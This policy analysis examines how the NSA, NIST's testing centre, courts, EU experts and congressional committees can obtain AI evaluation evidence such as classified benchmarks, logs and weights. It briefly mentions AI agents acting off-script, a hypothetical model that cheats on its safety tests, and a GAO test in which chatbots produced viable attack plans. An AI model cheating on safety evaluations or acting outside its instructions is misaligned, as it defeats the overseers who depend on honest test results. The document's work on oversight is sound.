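A team of cleared aides and technical experts needs permission from whoever holds the evidence. In the United States, the holder is usually an executive agency, an AI company, or both. A regulator or a judge can sometimes overrule a company's refusal, but hardly anyone can overrule an intelligence agency's.

### The NSA and its classified benchmark

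Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA a central role in judging how well AI models can hack. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process". They also had to set a threshold of hacking ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model counts as one after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

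The wording leaves unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reads the wording to mean that he decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it to mean that he does both, and objects that one official then sets and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch an error.

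The rest of the process is voluntary for developers. They can ask whether a model they are developing is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Section 3 expressly doesn't authorise a licensing requirement, and it isn't clear that a president could impose one alone. When officials were considering compulsory vetting, Lawfare could not identify the legal authority for it.

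Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that a company can't opt out of being labelled. The NSA decides, he wrote, using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense (2026). He is right about models already on the market, which the NSA can test without permission. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, so a developer that refuses can probably avoid the label until release. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model couldn't sue under it.

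The order does not mention Congress, and nobody has to send a committee the benchmark, the results or even a list of covered models. Congress can still investigate, because that power doesn't depend on executive orders, but a committee has to know enough to ask. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests some questions to start with, such as what will happen if major developers stay out, and whether 30 days is long enough to find the risks.

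Officials had finished the voluntary framework by early August, but the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. A senator who wants to know what a company may keep confidential during the 30 days therefore has to ask the White House or a company that has seen the terms. Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he didn't say which companies had agreed or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. The White House had also told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which are the easiest for an overseer to examine because anyone can download their weights.

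Semafor compared the arrangement with drug approval and car safety, where nobody would accept a secret test, though its columnist thought the government's test wasn't yet developed enough for there to be much to hide. The comparison with cars is only partly right, because a carmaker who knows how fast the test car will hit the wall still has to build a stronger car, whereas an AI developer who knows the test questions can train a model on the answers. Some of the questions might also help hackers. These are good reasons for keeping the questions secret, but not for withholding a general description of the threshold, the number of models tested or the share of tests that failed for technical reasons.

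### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The government already had a unit that tested AI models before release. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department.

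The centre's access depends on agreements with companies. The first agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, let NIST see major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). White House officials then told the centre to remove the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

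A small civilian unit has few people who can judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons or pathogens, and fewer who are cleared to compare those answers with secret research. In November 2024 the institute therefore set up an interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department, including ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. This was a sensible way to borrow experts who already had clearances, though they remained employees of the agencies that lent them.

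Few of the centre's own leaders have lasted long. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he became director. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been acting director since. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. At full price, the model use for 25 such investigations would take up the centre's whole annual budget.

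In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order. The centre kept testing models internally. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let it publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and pointed to the centre's reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company (Senator Budd's office, 2026). By 8 November the centre had not resumed publishing its research.

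The loss may be smaller than it looks for someone overseeing American companies. Budd's examples all concerned Chinese models, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency. But the institute published some results on those companies' models in late 2024, which a committee aide could read without anyone's permission.

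The centre can still publish advice. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A company can use these practices to prepare for such an incident, but an overseer can't learn from them how any particular model did in a test.

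Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said that three senior officials from the centre would also move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press, relying on two unnamed former officials, said that the staff would report informally to a White House office.

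Critics fear that political advisers could soften or suppress an unwelcome finding. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. A committee could still question Kratsios and Cairncross, who hold Senate-confirmed posts. But the White House could more easily claim privilege over what the testers told them than over a test report in a Commerce Department file.

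A statement on 2 December shows how little the public may learn from a government assessment. The NSA, CISA and Cairncross's office said that American AI companies had made discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies had examined the discoveries with the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They didn't name the affected systems, perhaps with good reason, since the names could tell attackers where to look. But a senator's cryptographer can't check the agencies' conclusion without knowing which systems to study.

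### What companies allow

Outside evaluators see only what their agreement with a company allows. Some can only send prompts to a test version of the model, while others read logs, question staff or receive unpublished results. The Associated Press reports that the biggest companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A company may also reserve the right to approve what evaluators publish, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

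Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go further by placing outside evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this for AI companies in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator who works in the building for months can see a test being set up, notice an odd result and ask for a follow-up run, rather than relying on transcripts that staff chose after an incident.

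But unless the contract provides otherwise, the company still chooses the evaluator, controls what she publishes and can end her access. Suppose she finds that a model about to go on sale cheats on its safety tests, and the company asks her to leave that afternoon. If her contract lets her tell a regulator or a congressional committee, she can still report what she found. Otherwise she may not even be able to say why she left. British officials dealt with part of this problem at the Huawei centre by choosing its senior staff and vetting all its staff, but no outside body has those powers over evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI.

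Auditors may arrive sooner. In late September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to aim for an independent committee of each board to review compliance by 31 January 2027. As of November, the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

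An auditor hired by the company answers first to the company. Financial auditors do too, but they still catch some errors, and they work to published standards, risk losing their licences and sign reports that investors can read. Few of these safeguards apply to AI auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if companies also hire their own evaluators. One possible role is checking the auditors' work, which would cost much less than repeating it.

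### Experts sent by a regulator

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint experts to do it, including members of the scientific panel that advises it. It can do this when the documents it has obtained aren't enough to show whether the provider is complying with the law, or when it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The experts must have the right expertise and be independent of every AI provider.

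The Commission can ask for access through the company's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. Its request must give reasons and set a deadline. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can refuse access and pay the fine, or challenge the decision in court, but it can't reject the expert because of their published views. Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the law to keep the company's trade secrets and source code confidential.

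The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how well they work. Narrow fields have few experts, and an independence rule that excludes anyone tied to any provider may rule out many of those who have worked on the largest models. Article 92 also wouldn't help with the NSA's benchmark, because the Commission could make an American company open its model to a German researcher but couldn't make the NSA show her the classified questions.

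US state laws have mostly relied on disclosure. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. An aide can learn from this whether anyone independent looked at the model. But the act does not itself require a company to hire an evaluator or give a state official the right to send one, so the company still decides whether outsiders review its models.

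### Experts in a lawsuit

Courts have a long-established way to decide whether a particular expert may see a company's secrets. Before the two sides exchange evidence, the judge usually issues a protective order, which limits who may read confidential material and what they may do with it. The federal court in northern California, where many AI companies are based, has a model order for highly sensitive material such as source code. Under that order, a party that wants to show the material to an expert must first give the other side the expert's name, CV, employer and recent sources of income. The other side then has a set time to object in writing, with reasons. If they can't agree, the judge decides, and the objecting party must show that the risk of harm outweighs the need for the expert to see the material.

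A company might reasonably object to an expert who also advises a rival, since he can't forget the company's code when he goes back to work. The judge could exclude him, or admit him on condition that he does no competing work for a year. The judge ought to reject an objection that he is a well-known critic of the company, because critics aren't more likely than anyone else to leak code. When the NSA decides that a senator's specialist has no need to know, it never has to argue its case to a neutral person.

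In their New York copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers wanted their experts to analyse ChatGPT conversations for copied articles. OpenAI objected to producing 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, mainly to protect its users' privacy. A magistrate judge ordered it to produce them, and the district judge upheld her order in January 2026. Part of the answer to the privacy objection was the protective order, which limits who can read the conversations.

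A company that provides evidence on its own machines can disrupt experts' work even if it doesn't object to any of them. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased results that the publishers' experts had produced while searching OpenAI's training data on machines it had set up for them. The publishers said they lost a week's work. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested. Nobody showed that the erasure was deliberate. Still, experts who examine a company's model on its computers would benefit from agreeing in advance that they can keep a separate copy of their results.

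Courts can afford this care because a lawsuit may last years, whereas a dispute over one expert could outlast a government review.

### A Senate committee checks the NSA's decision

Suppose the NSA tests a new model and decides it falls below the threshold. A former tester tells the Senate intelligence committee, which oversees the agency, that this was a mistake. The committee wants to find out who is right.

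The NSA might have measured the model badly or set the threshold in the wrong place. For example, the benchmark might have 200 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60 per cent, and the model might complete 110, or 55 per cent. If the model's tools had stopped working in 20 of the tasks it failed, leaving those out would raise its score to 110 of 180, or 61 per cent, and make it a covered model. The committee could discover this only from the logs. Whether 60 per cent was a sensible threshold depends on how hard the tasks are, and someone has to read the benchmark to judge that.

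| Evidence | Who has it | Who could examine it for the committee | Who could refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark and threshold | The NSA and its partner agencies | Members, cleared committee aides, a cleared consultant | The NSA, or another agency whose material is in it |
| Logs of the test | The NSA, and perhaps the company | The same people | The NSA, the company, or both |
| Weights | The company, and the NSA only if the company supplied them | Specialists who sign the company's agreement | The company |

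The benchmark is the simplest of the three, because the government owns it and only the government can refuse to share it. The committee's members need no clearance, and its aides may already have access to sensitive compartmented information. But the NSA could say that a summary is enough for oversight, or that the treasury secretary or CISA must also agree. If the benchmark belongs to a special access programme, each aide needs a separate read-in. And the aides might be lawyers and former intelligence analysts who couldn't tell a hard hacking task from an easy one. The chair could nominate a specialist as a consultant, but the specialist would wait about five months for a clearance, based on the early-2026 average, and the NSA could still decide that she didn't need to know.

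Both the NSA and the company might be able to withhold the logs, because the logs mix classified questions with the company's settings. The NSA could truthfully tell the committee that it had promised to keep the settings secret. If the company let the NSA run the test on the company's servers, the company may have its own copy of the logs, but it couldn't lawfully give the classified parts to an uncleared aide. A subpoena to the company might be more effective than one to the NSA, because a 1978 law lets the Senate ask a court to enforce subpoenas against private parties but not against officials who refuse on the executive's behalf. But if the company is a federal contractor, the November 2026 order requires it to withhold whatever officials deem privileged.

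The NSA may never have had the weights. As Defense One points out, "access" could mean a copy in a government computer system or only the use of a service that the company controls. A committee that subpoenaed the weights would have to guard a file that foreign spies would want to steal, so it would do better to ask for a week on the company's machines, with permission to fine-tune a version without safety filters. A specialist who doesn't use the NSA's questions needs no clearance for this and could start as soon as the company agreed.

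The specialist could then write her own hacking tasks and see whether the model was stronger than the NSA believed. She couldn't tell from her results whether it crossed a threshold she wasn't allowed to know. But a cleared aide who had read the benchmark could compare her tasks with the NSA's, and ask the agency to run ten of them while he watched. The committee would learn a good deal without the specialist seeing anything classified.

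Even if everyone refused, the committee could test the public version. GAO did something similar in spring 2026, when its staff posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. All four provided information that could help someone carry out an attack, and outside experts confirmed for GAO that the plans were viable, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO withheld the prompts and details from its report.

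Nobody could refuse GAO's staff or its experts access, because the evidence was available to any customer. But one test per model doesn't show much about how often each would help an attacker. The public version may also refuse hacking tasks that the version the NSA tested would complete, and it isn't available until the company releases it, after the 30 days are over.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked GAO for that work, is expected to become chair of the Senate's homeland security committee in January. She could ask the auditors to examine the NSA's classification next. The NSA might answer that this was core intelligence work. That argument would be weak, since rating a commercial product isn't collecting intelligence, but the NSA makes the initial decision.

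### Assessors from federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes putting a third party between developers and the agencies that judge their models. Under the plan, which Mingyan Liu published in October 2026, the Defense Department would name some federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Private bodies, such as universities and non-profits, run these centres for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. Liu's examples are a MITRE centre for national security engineering, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

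The assessor would pass its work to the cleared agencies, which would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, a programme in which independent assessors test the security of cloud services before federal agencies approve them. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because companies currently can't tell what would qualify them for early access to a powerful model.

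The plan's main advantage is that the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, many of whom hold clearances, so the NSA wouldn't have to start vetting university researchers when a model arrived. The centres also have agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

Liu accepts that an assessor would add cost, but considers it manageable because the centres already have defence contracts. This may be optimistic, because their engineers have other projects and people who can test the newest models can earn far more at the companies that make them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so the Defense Department would have to take money from something else or ask Congress for more. If Congress paid, it could attach conditions, such as requiring a copy of every assessment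 for the intelligence committees.

An assessor would also add time, and there are only 30 days, but they could do much of the checking before any model arrives. They could spend the spring looking for faulty tasks, broken tools and bad scoring rules in the benchmark, then need only a few days to check a sample of logs from each new model. In the committee's case, an assessor would probably have noticed the 20 failures caused by broken tools.

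The hardest objection to answer is that the centres are independent of AI companies but not of the government. The NSA sponsors one of the four suggested centres, the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. A centre that told the NSA its benchmark was poor would be criticising a customer or a customer's colleagues. Liu treats the centres' existing relationships with these agencies as an advantage. They do help with speed and trust, but they are a disadvantage when a centre has to judge whether the NSA made a mistake.

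The Energy Department's national laboratories might be better placed to answer that question. Most are also federally funded research centres. They have cleared scientists and very large computers, and they don't depend on the defence secretary for most of their money. But some have partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, which would make those laboratories less independent of the companies. An overseer could use a defence centre to check a finding that favoured a company, and an Energy Department laboratory to check one that favoured the NSA.

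The NSA could keep the assessment to itself unless a law required otherwise, wherever the assessor came from. Congress could require the assessor to send its report to the intelligence committees and the NSA on the same day, and let either committee's chair and ranking member jointly ask the assessor to examine a particular model. The NSA would keep control of the benchmark, and the committees would hear from cleared specialists who had already seen the benchmark, without having to win a need-to-know dispute over each specialist. The committees would still need the company's agreement or a subpoena to obtain the weights.

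Some members of Congress want to make testing compulsory. One House bill, H.R. 6356, would require evaluations of certain models before their release. Companies could no longer opt out, but if the results were secret, the committee would have the same problem as with voluntary tests. Budd's more modest request, that the civilian centre publish where possible, would cost almost nothing and would let any specialist, cleared or not, check the unclassified part of the government's work.
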